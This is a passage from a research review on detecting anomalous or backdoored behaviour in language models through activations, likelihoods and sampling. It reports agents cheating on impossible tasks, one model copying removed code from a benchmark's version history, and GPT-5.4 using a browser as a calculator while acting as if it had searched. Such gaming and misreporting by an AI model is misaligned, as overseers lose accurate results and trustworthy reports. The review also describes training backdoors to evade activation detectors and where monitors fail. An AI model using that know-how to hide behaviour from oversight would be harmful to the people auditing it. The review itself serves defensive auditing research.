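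Llama's result was more typical. Johnston and colleagues report both figures for 22 combinations of model and detector, and in 19 of them the AUROC was higher where the characters agree. Many of the differences are small, and the 19 results aren't independent because the combinations share the same data. But the results don't support the idea that a detector's score rises with how wrong an individual answer is.

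The detectors seem to respond to which character the model is answering for, whether or not the answer changes. This weakens the link between the size of a behavioural deviation and how easy it is to detect. It isn't a failure for ARC's purposes, because mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to catch a model that reaches the right answer for an unusual reason, such as by following Bob's rule.

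### Label imbalance and separability

Two datasets had a severe, unintended imbalance between "true" and "false" answers. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and over 99% were "false" among the hard ones. Population's questions ask whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and smaller cities count as harder, so for Alice the easy answers were all "true" and the hard ones all "false". In both datasets, a detector could flag hard questions as anomalous even when Alice was answering them.

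Imbalance may explain the poor results on SciQ, where detection failed on both models. It can't alone explain Llama's result on Population, because the imbalance was the same for Mistral, on which quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest why the imbalance didn't prevent detection there. In a middle layer, Alice's prompts differed from Bob's mainly along one direction, and easy questions differed from hard ones along another.

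Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts were, using the squared distance between their means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ again an exception. Activation distance therefore predicted detection better than output distance did. This is hardly surprising, since the detectors work on activations, but it doesn't explain why some strong quirks produce such a small internal difference.

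In EleutherAI's plots for the sentiment task, activations from a middle layer of Mistral cluster by whether the correct answer was "true" or "false" and, less clearly, by whether Alice and Bob agreed. Alice's prompts are not separated from Bob's in that layer, and are only slightly separated in a later one. One possible explanation is that the model computes both answers for every question and selects one near the end, so most of its processing is the same for both characters.

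The plots show only the most prominent patterns in the activations, though, and the difference was still present. On the same dataset, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.975, while the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over layers, had only 0.597. Sentiment is therefore an exception mainly for detectors that use only trusted data.

The Population result on Llama is harder to explain. The highest AUROC reported for any detector on it is about 0.62. If the quirk appeared in the model's answers to the test questions, the model's last-layer activations must have differed at least as much as the answers did, and a better detector could have used that difference. Alternatively, the quirk may have been strong on average but weak on the hard questions that made up the test.

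### What later detectors have added

These results date from April 2025, and researchers have since reported better ones on related tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that estimates how far the trusted data can account for a model's response to a new input. It uses the effect that small changes to the weights would have, and does not rely on activations. Its AUROC was above 0.98 on several types of planted backdoor in language models, even when the attacker had disguised the activations.

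In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) kept the Mahalanobis distance but applied it to the change in activations from each layer to the next. Their detector learns what is normal from 200 clean examples. They tested it on four models with 14 planted backdoors each. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, it missed fewer than 1% of attacks but wrongly blocked about 15% of normal prompts. It missed 4.2% of attacks on Llama 3 8B, which was again the most difficult model.

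That figure leaves out one Llama model, which had started to show the planted behaviour on clean prompts as well. The detector missed 77% of attacks on this model because its activations were almost the same with and without the trigger. The deviation was more frequent, and in that sense larger, than a backdoor that stays dormant, but it was harder to detect because it had become part of the model's baseline.

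Min and colleagues also trained backdoored versions of Llama 3 8B with a penalty for triggering their detector. With a light penalty, the detector still caught every attack. Under the heaviest penalty, it missed 76.5% of attacks with one type of backdoor, compared with 16.5% and 4% for two others. So for at least some behaviours, training can greatly shrink the internal deviation while preserving much of the behavioural deviation.

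Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) test strength most directly, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations. An auditor can run many prompts through both models and look at those with the highest scores.

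On eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The signal was weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, a behaviour nobody had planted for the experiment. Politically sensitive prompts scored 5 standard deviations above normal on Qwen2.5 and 0.85 on DeepSeek.

Haselhorst and colleagues then followed the formation of a backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Within the first few dozen training steps, general prompts about Harry Potter already scored in the top 5%, although the backdoor was still unreliable and often activated when it shouldn't. The score kept rising until the backdoor stabilised. The theory predicts this pattern when a single behaviour grows stronger and the detector responds to it.

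They also tried to hide the backdoor by penalising differences between the suspect model's activations and the clean model's. The table shows one version of this experiment. The score is how many standard deviations above normal the general prompts about Harry Potter were, and the rank is their place among 518 groups of prompts.

| Weight of the penalty | How often the backdoor fires when it should | Score | Rank |
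|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

A backdoor that fires less often generally gives a weaker signal, although the score is higher when it fires 31% of the time than when it fires 48% of the time. The penalty also acts directly on the activations, so the table doesn't separate the decline caused by the weaker behaviour from the decline caused by the attempt to hide it. The measurements made as the backdoor formed don't have this problem, but they cover only one behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters.

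## When does a detector's score stop tracking the size of a deviation?

A larger deviation is easier to detect only if the detector gives it a more unusual score. This did not always happen with the quirky models, where detectors missed some strong quirks. A score can stop tracking a deviation's size when normal activations vary a lot in the same direction as the deviation, when the score falls as the deviation grows, or when the baseline already contains the deviation.

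### Noisy and quiet directions

The formula for the separation that a shift of strength α along v allows, d' = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), follows from the likelihood-ratio test. Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let x be the difference between some observed activations and μ. The log-density of x is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant if the case is normal, and −½(x − αv)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − αv) plus the same constant if it is anomalous. Subtracting the first from the second gives the log-likelihood ratio:

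αvᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½α²vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Only the first term depends on x, so the best possible test flags a case when s = vᵀΣ⁻¹x is high enough. The variance of s is vᵀΣ⁻¹v in both normal and anomalous cases, but its mean is 0 in normal cases and αvᵀΣ⁻¹v in anomalous ones. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation gives the formula.

Suppose normal activations have variances of 100 and 1 in two uncorrelated directions. A shift of 10 in the first direction is one standard deviation, so the best detector has an AUROC of 0.76. A shift of 3 in the second is three standard deviations, which raises the AUROC to 0.98, so the shorter shift is much easier to detect.

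A detector using straight-line distance from the mean would rank these shifts the other way round. In normal cases, the squared distance averages 101, with a standard deviation of about 141. The shift of 10 adds 100 to that average, while the shift of 3 adds only 9, which would hardly be noticeable.

The separation also depends on the mean. Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive a version of the test in which μ depends on the prompt, so the activations are compared with those expected for that prompt. Many detectors use a single mean for all prompts, so ordinary differences between prompts add noise. If the standard deviation of these differences is three times that of the remaining variation, the total standard deviation is √10 (about 3.2) times what it would be with a prompt-specific mean, and the separation is smaller by the same factor.

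### The cost of not knowing the direction

An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't know v, and the Mahalanobis distance can fail to reveal a shift in a single direction, as in the earlier example with 1,000 directions. Real models have more directions, since each layer of Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B outputs 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. In d dimensions, the squared distance of a normal case has a mean of d and a variance of 2d, so here its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is about 90. A shift of 9.5 standard deviations in one direction adds 9.5², or about 90, so even a shift this large raises the score by only one of the score's own standard deviations.

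The table compares this detector with one that knows the direction in advance.

| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC if the direction is known | AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 9.5 | above 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 19 | above 0.999 | above 0.99 |

The Mahalanobis distance rises with the size of the shift, so a large shift is easier to detect than a small one in the same direction. But a shift of 9.5 standard deviations is as hard to detect with this method as a shift of 1 is with a detector that is given the direction of the shift in advance. The relative size of two deviations is therefore a poor guide to which one an auditor will find, unless the auditor knows as much about one as about the other.

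The problem gets slowly worse as the number of dimensions grows. The signal grows with the square of the shift and the noise with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the shift needed for a given AUROC grows with the fourth root of that number. If a detector added up the squared distances from 16 independent layers and the deviation appeared in only one of them, the shift would have to be twice as large, or 19 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.76. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that classical statistical tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution can also lose power on high-dimensional data.

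These figures assume that the detector uses the exact Σ. In practice it uses an estimate from trusted data. With fewer than 4,097 examples, there are directions in which the examples don't vary at all, so the estimate has no inverse. A shift along one of those directions may then count for far too much or for nothing, depending on how the detector treats them.

A detector trained on known anomalies does not have to search every direction, but it may miss anomalies in other directions. This happened with the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report shifts in their own activations.

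### Classifiers that become more confident far from their training data

In the examples so far, a larger shift in a given direction always gets a higher score. Some other scores fall as the shift grows, so the most extreme cases look the most normal.

One common score is a classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The classifier calculates a number for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, low confidence can indicate an anomaly.

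*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a detector's score can stop tracking the size of a deviation for a large family of neural networks. These networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus constants.

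For almost any input x, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region as α grows, because the regions are convex and a straight line can't re-enter a convex region it has left. In that region, the network's output for class k is α(wₖ·x) + aₖ, with wₖ and aₖ fixed. The gap between the highest output and each of the others therefore grows linearly with α, and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same wₖ in that region, a condition that a normally trained network is very likely to meet.

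For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their outputs is 0.1α. The confidence is 52% for the original input (α = 1), 73% when α is 10, and 99.3% when α is 50.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until classifiers labelled them with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

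Pixel values have a maximum, so scaled-up images usually aren't valid, and the theorem applies only to inputs without such a limit. But even when the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the classifiers were more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was still useful for ordinary unfamiliar images, separating house numbers from its own test images with an AUROC of 0.85. When the researchers instead searched near noise images for ones the classifier labelled with high confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.035. So a detector that works on realistic anomalies can fail completely on images that look like nothing in the training data.

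The paper also proposes a partial remedy, training the classifier to give low confidence on noise images, including the worst cases near each one. This raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.999 with hardly any effect on ordinary accuracy. It also raised the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but the theorem still applied to the retrained network, so the problem remained. Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance from stored training examples, give every class nearly equal confidence far from those examples.

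The theorem shows that low confidence isn't a reliable sign of distance from the training data in general, but it doesn't cover language models directly. Their inputs come from a finite vocabulary, so nobody can scale a prompt up indefinitely, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

### Generative models that find foreign data more likely

A more obvious way to detect unfamiliar data is to train a model to estimate the probability density of normal data, then flag anything to which it gives a low density, or likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can also fail. They trained Glow, which calculates an image's likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers from SVHN.

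Likelihoods here are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on images of house numbers. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average difference for a whole image is about 3,300 bits. This means the density was typically higher for a house number by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

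The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that this happens because SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two sets have similar average pixel values but SVHN varies less around them. Suppose normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log-density of a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the mean. Normal points have a squared distance of about 1,000. If the foreign data have the same mean but a variance of 0.5, their squared distance is only about 500, so their log-density is about 250 higher. The density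 is highest at the mean, although almost no normal point lies near it.

| Variance of the foreign data | AUROC if low density counts as anomalous |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as normal) | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | practically 0 |

Further down the table, the deviation is larger but the ranking is worse. In this example, low density is equivalent to a large Mahalanobis distance, so detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to activations can fail in the same way. If a hidden behaviour made a model's activations unusually uniform, these detectors would score them as more normal than usual.

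An identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived in 2022 shows when the order reverses. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on it. Write P for the normal data, Q for the foreign data, M for the trained model's distribution and H for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Then

average log-likelihood of normal data − average log-likelihood of foreign data = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

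The difference should be positive. The first term, KL(Q‖M), is the divergence between the foreign data and the model, and it raises the difference. But if the foreign data are much less spread out than the normal data, the entropy terms can outweigh it. In the example with a variance of 0.5, the first term is 97, the second is 0 because the model is perfect, and the entropy terms add up to −347, for a total of −250. A better model of the normal data would therefore not solve the problem.

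### Replies to the likelihood problem

The most direct response is to flag likelihoods that are either too high or too low. This is a typicality test, which checks whether a case is typical of the normal data. In the Gaussian example with a variance of 0.9, flagging squared distances far from 1,000 in either direction raises the AUROC from 0.05 to about 0.9. Kim and Yoon also survey methods that divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, or adjust it for how simple an image is, for instance using its compressed file size.

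*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers a reason why simplicity matters. A model can assign a high density to a region so small in volume that it almost never generates anything there. This can happen around foreign data that have fewer independent ways of varying than the normal data, but not when the two datasets are swapped. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise finds that the problem is most pronounced when the normal data are more complex, and that partly trained models detect foreign data better than fully trained ones in most cases. However, Nalisnick and colleagues found that foreign data received higher densities than normal data throughout training on CIFAR-10, so stopping early may reduce the effect without removing it.

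Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before calculating its likelihood. They use a separate network to measure how similar the image is to stored normal examples, and add more noise to less similar images, which raises the entropy of the foreign data. This corrected the order on ten pairs of datasets. However, the method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise, so the useful information evidently came from the separate network's similarity score rather than from the image's likelihood.

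Another approach is to calculate the likelihood of something other than pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model, still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. When they trained it on features from the internal layers of an image classifier, it correctly gave the CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

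They then tested this approach on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with features from networks trained without labels. When the foreign images were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the AUROC was 0.993 with features from DINOv2 but 0.414 with features from MAE. A nearest-neighbour detector, which doesn't use likelihoods, also had an AUROC below 0.5 with the MAE features. So the likelihood score can work well if the features are suitable, but unsuitable features can make even other kinds of detector tend to rate foreign images as less unusual than ImageNet ones.

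### Inverted scores in language models

Something similar happens with activations. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) finds the direction in which a model's activations vary most across 200 harmless prompts, then measures the angle between this direction and the activations for new prompts. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the average angle was about 103° for harmful prompts and 67° for normal ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was about 77° for harmful prompts and 104° for normal ones. A detector that treated larger angles as more suspicious would work on the first model but rank the prompts backwards on the second.

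Llorente-Saguer therefore scored how far the angle was from its normal average in either direction. On six versions of the two models, this score separated harmful from normal prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937. The result is encouraging, but both models are very small, and he used the harmful test prompts to choose the best layer. The harmful prompts also all came from one collection and the normal ones from another. The angles of the harmful prompts varied only about a tenth as much as those of the normal ones, possibly because the harmful collection has a uniform style. The detector may therefore have responded partly to style.

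When the direction of the change is known, a two-sided test catches fewer anomalies than a one-sided test. If anomalous scores lie two standard deviations above normal ones, a one-sided test catches 37% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate, while a two-sided test catches 28% because half of its allowed false positives go to cases that score unusually low.

One of EleutherAI's anomaly scores tended to rate normal behaviour in the quirky models as more suspicious than anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI added random noise to a model's weights and measured how large the noise had to be before the output changed by a fixed amount. It used this to estimate a "local volume", which is small if a little noise changes the output a lot. It expected anomalous behaviour to be fragile, so it treated small volumes as suspicious. The average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.380, where 0.5 is chance. It was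 0.392 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.346 where they disagree, so the ranking was slightly worse where the behavioural deviation was larger.

Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.62, but an auditor would need labelled anomalies to know to reverse it. EleutherAI also measured how far a case's response to the noise was from that of the trusted data. This distance gave an AUROC of 0.572, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance between activations.

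The group was similarly surprised when it used local volume to look for whole models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Strong random noise in the activations changed the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones, while noise in the weights changed them slightly less. EleutherAI attributes the failure of local volume to the weights, which compress all of the training data together and have no clear individual meaning. This doesn't rule out every method that perturbs weights, since the functional attribution detector also relies on small changes to the weights and later did well on planted backdoors.

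A more strongly planted behaviour is not necessarily easier to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that backdoor detectors did worse on models trained either more or less intensely than the benchmark default.

### When the outlier is part of the baseline

An auditor with no trusted data can only compare each case with the rest of the sample. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the sample mean. If the auditor measures how often ten models show some behaviour, this rule can never flag any of them, however extreme one is.

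To see why, let D be the difference between one value and the mean of all n values, including itself. The differences from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 differences add up to −D. Their squares add up to at least D²/(n − 1), which is the total when they are all equal. The sum of all the squares is therefore at least D² + D²/(n − 1), or D²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance, and dividing D by its square root gives the z-score:

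z ≤ (n − 1)/√n

For ten values, the limit is 2.85. It first exceeds 3 with eleven values.

In the next table, nine models have rates spaced evenly from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the tenth has a higher rate. The last column uses a robust score, explained below.

| Rate in the tenth model | z-score within the sample of ten | z-score compared with the other nine | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.20 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
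| 5% | 2.79 | 15 | 11 |
| 60% | 2.85 | 215 | 159 |

In the second column, a rate of 60% hardly scores higher than a rate of 5%, because the outlier increases the standard deviation almost as fast as it moves away from the mean.

Activations have the same problem. The squared Mahalanobis distance between a case and the mean of its own sample can't exceed (n − 1)²/n. If there are at least n − 1 dimensions, every case normally reaches this limit, provided that the detector ignores directions in which the sample doesn't vary. With 200 prompts and 4,096 activations, every prompt would have a squared distance of 198, whether or not some were anomalous. Detectors with a separate set of trusted examples, such as those Johnston and colleagues tested, avoid this limit because the baseline doesn't include the case being examined.

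Leaving each model out of its own baseline solves the problem if there is only one outlier, as the third column shows. It may fail if there are two, because each outlier is in the baseline for the other. This is known as masking. If k out of n values share the same extreme value and the rest are equal, the z-score of each outlier is

z = √[(n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)]

With two outliers among ten models, each has a z-score of 1.90. Leaving one of them out of the baseline raises its z-score only to 2.67, still below 3. A larger sample helps only if the outliers remain a small share of it. Among 100 models, a single outlier has a z-score of 9.9, five outliers have 4.3 each, and ten have 2.98 each. None of these z-scores depends on the size of the deviation. In large samples, the z-score depends only on the share of outliers, and it falls below 3 once they make up more than a tenth of the sample.

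The usual solution is to use estimates that a few extreme values can't move far. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, replaces the standard deviation. Multiplying the median absolute deviation by about 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for Gaussian data. The robust z-score in the table uses these two estimates. If the model with a rate of 1.4% had a rate of 60% instead, like the existing outlier, both outliers would still have a robust z-score of 159.

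Robust estimates can be less sensitive to small deviations. In the table, the robust score misses the rate of 2%, while the comparison with the other nine models catches it. Robust estimates also rely on most of the sample being normal. If six of the ten models had a rate of 60%, the median would be 60%, and the four normal models would look anomalous.

### Behaviours that every model shares

The same limit applies to comparisons between groups of models. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents when nobody knows what to look for. It breaks records of the agents' work into individual actions, such as running a command. A language model summarises each action, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. For each group g, such as all the actions by one model, it then calculates a difference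 at every point p on the map:

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

A human reviewer starts with the actions where this difference is large. The method worked well in three tests. In one, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary programming tasks with its actions on impossible ones, which it could pass only by cheating. The reviewer would have found a confirmed case of cheating after checking about 4 actions, compared with 91 when checking in random order.

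But if every group misbehaves equally often, the difference is zero, no matter how high the rate. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens in this case. The difference can also mislead when groups share a misbehaviour at different rates. Suppose one model cheats in 40% of its actions and four others cheat in 10% of theirs. The difference is +30 percentage points for the first model. For each of the others it is −7.5 points, because the models they are compared with cheat 17.5% of the time on average, so four models that cheat regularly would look better than normal.

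Something like this may have happened in the team's main discovery. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The project's version history still contained the original code, and the comparison revealed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The scores of four other models also fell, by about 12.5 percentage points each, although the behaviour had stood out only in MiniMax-M2.5. But the evidence about these four is weak. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were only 16 tasks and that each of the four models lost just two.

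Without a comparison between groups, the tool can still check common types of action first. In two of the three tests, this found misbehaviour almost as quickly as the comparison did. In the test with impossible tasks, however, the average number of actions before the first confirmed case rose from 4 to 62.

An auditor can sometimes detect a shared behaviour by choosing a different baseline. The test with impossible tasks compared one model with itself under different conditions, so it could reveal cheating even if every other model cheated in the same way. Older models may also serve as a baseline for newer ones if the behaviour appeared recently. An auditor can also judge each action against a fixed standard, but this requires knowing what counts as misbehaviour. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through a project's history, the model treated the action as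 routine until they gave it a report that explained the loophole.

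## Can a behaviour be extreme and still too rare to find?

A detector can score only the replies an auditor collects, so it will miss a behaviour that appears in none of them, however severe it is. The pharmacy model's wrong dose is easy to miss this way because it occurs in one conversation in 10,000.

### Why severity can't make up for rarity

Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves differently from its original on a share p of prompts and identically on the rest. If the total variation distance between the two models' replies to the affected prompts is t, the average distance over all prompts is p × t. The pharmacy model's dose fault is a complete change (t = 1) on one prompt in 10,000, so the average distance is only 0.0001. A behaviour that became 0.01 percentage points more likely on every prompt would produce the same average.

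This average ignores severity. An auditor could include it by giving each reply a harm score and checking whether the average score has risen. Suppose normal scores have a standard deviation of σ and a faulty reply scores S points higher. With n replies, the expected rise is pS. Measured in standard errors, that is

z = pS√n / √(σ² + p(1 − p)S²)

When S is small, z grows with it. But an occasional huge score also makes the average vary more between samples, so as S increases, z levels off at √(np/(1 − p)). For 1,000 replies and a rate of 1 in 10,000, that limit is 0.32 standard errors, however harmful the behaviour is. About 90% of samples of that size contain no instance of the behaviour.

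### How many replies does it take to see the behaviour once?

The chance that n independent replies all lack the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one instance, this must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p). When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log(0.05) is close to −3, which gives

n ≈ 3/p

| Rate of the behaviour | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one instance | Average instances per day in a service with a million queries a day |
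|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 0.01 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation because models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in how often they fail. An auditor who tests 1,000 prompts will probably see no failures from either a model that fails once in 10,000 replies or one that fails once in a million, even though the first will fail a hundred times as often in use.

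*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke various rules in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, as judged by another model. Per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content about 110 times and disallowed content about self-harm 3.7 times. An auditor would need about 81,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the self-harm failure at least once.

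Severity reduces these numbers only if it makes an instance easier to recognise. If an auditor recognises a share s of the instances, the auditor needs 3/(ps) replies. Suppose an auditor without medical training notices the tenfold overdose one time in ten but would always notice a thousandfold one. The auditor needs about 300,000 conversations to find the tenfold overdose and about 30,000 to find the thousandfold one. An even larger overdose would still take about 30,000, because the auditor already notices every thousandfold one.

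Williams and colleagues also treat sample size and the auditor's sensitivity as separate problems. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 replies for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new types. On these assumptions, the search could rule out only types more frequent than about 1 in 35,000 replies. If one appearance had been enough and there had been only one type to find, the same sample could have ruled out a type more frequent than about 1 in 233,000.

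### Rare at random or tied to a trigger?

An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in different ways. One model might give a wrong dose at random, whatever the drug. The pharmacy model gives it every time, but only for one drug that few customers ask about. An auditor could find the random fault by asking about any drug often enough, but could find the pharmacy model's fault only by asking about the affected drug, even after a million questions about others.

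For a behaviour that depends on a trigger, the p in 3/p is the share of the auditor's own prompts that contain the trigger. A well-chosen set of prompts can therefore find the behaviour with far fewer prompts than random sampling. If the chain sells 3,000 drugs, an auditor who asks for the dose of each one will find the fault within 3,000 questions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that much rare misbehaviour is partly random. The study gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of these may be mistakes by the model that judged the answers, since a false-alarm rate of one in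 10,000 answers would flag 63% of requests. But the same procedure flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, so the false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was evidently lower than that.

A slight change in wording can also work much like a trigger. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make a harmful answer more likely, yet the chance of one often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the most effective rewording. Asking the original question 10,000 times would have had about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 96% for asking the reworded one 15 times.

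Tests can also miss a behaviour because the test environment differs from real use. Before releasing a model, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with its predecessor, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than to the choice of conversations. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal faults that come with a model's new abilities.

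*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find certain planted behaviours by querying the model.

### Estimating probabilities without waiting for an instance

When the behaviour is random and the auditor already has a suitable prompt, some methods need fewer replies than sampling until it appears. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered model. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing an instance. The method requires access to the model's weights and doesn't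 identify which prompts to try.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, if each of five steps has a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An auditor can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers could adapt many more methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

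### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures on prompts that nobody has tested. They start from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if the model never misbehaves during the test, because a prompt that would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts is riskier than one that would do so once in a billion.

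The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line's slope, a, and intercept, b, to the ten highest scores in the sample. They then extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a, and use that score as their forecast for the worst of n prompts.

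Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. A straight line in ψ means the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one of them should exceed | Source |
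|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds any chosen threshold. It also helps predict the chance of at least one failure in n conversations, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n prompts, where p is each prompt's elicitation probability. This chance can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

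### How accurate are the forecasts?

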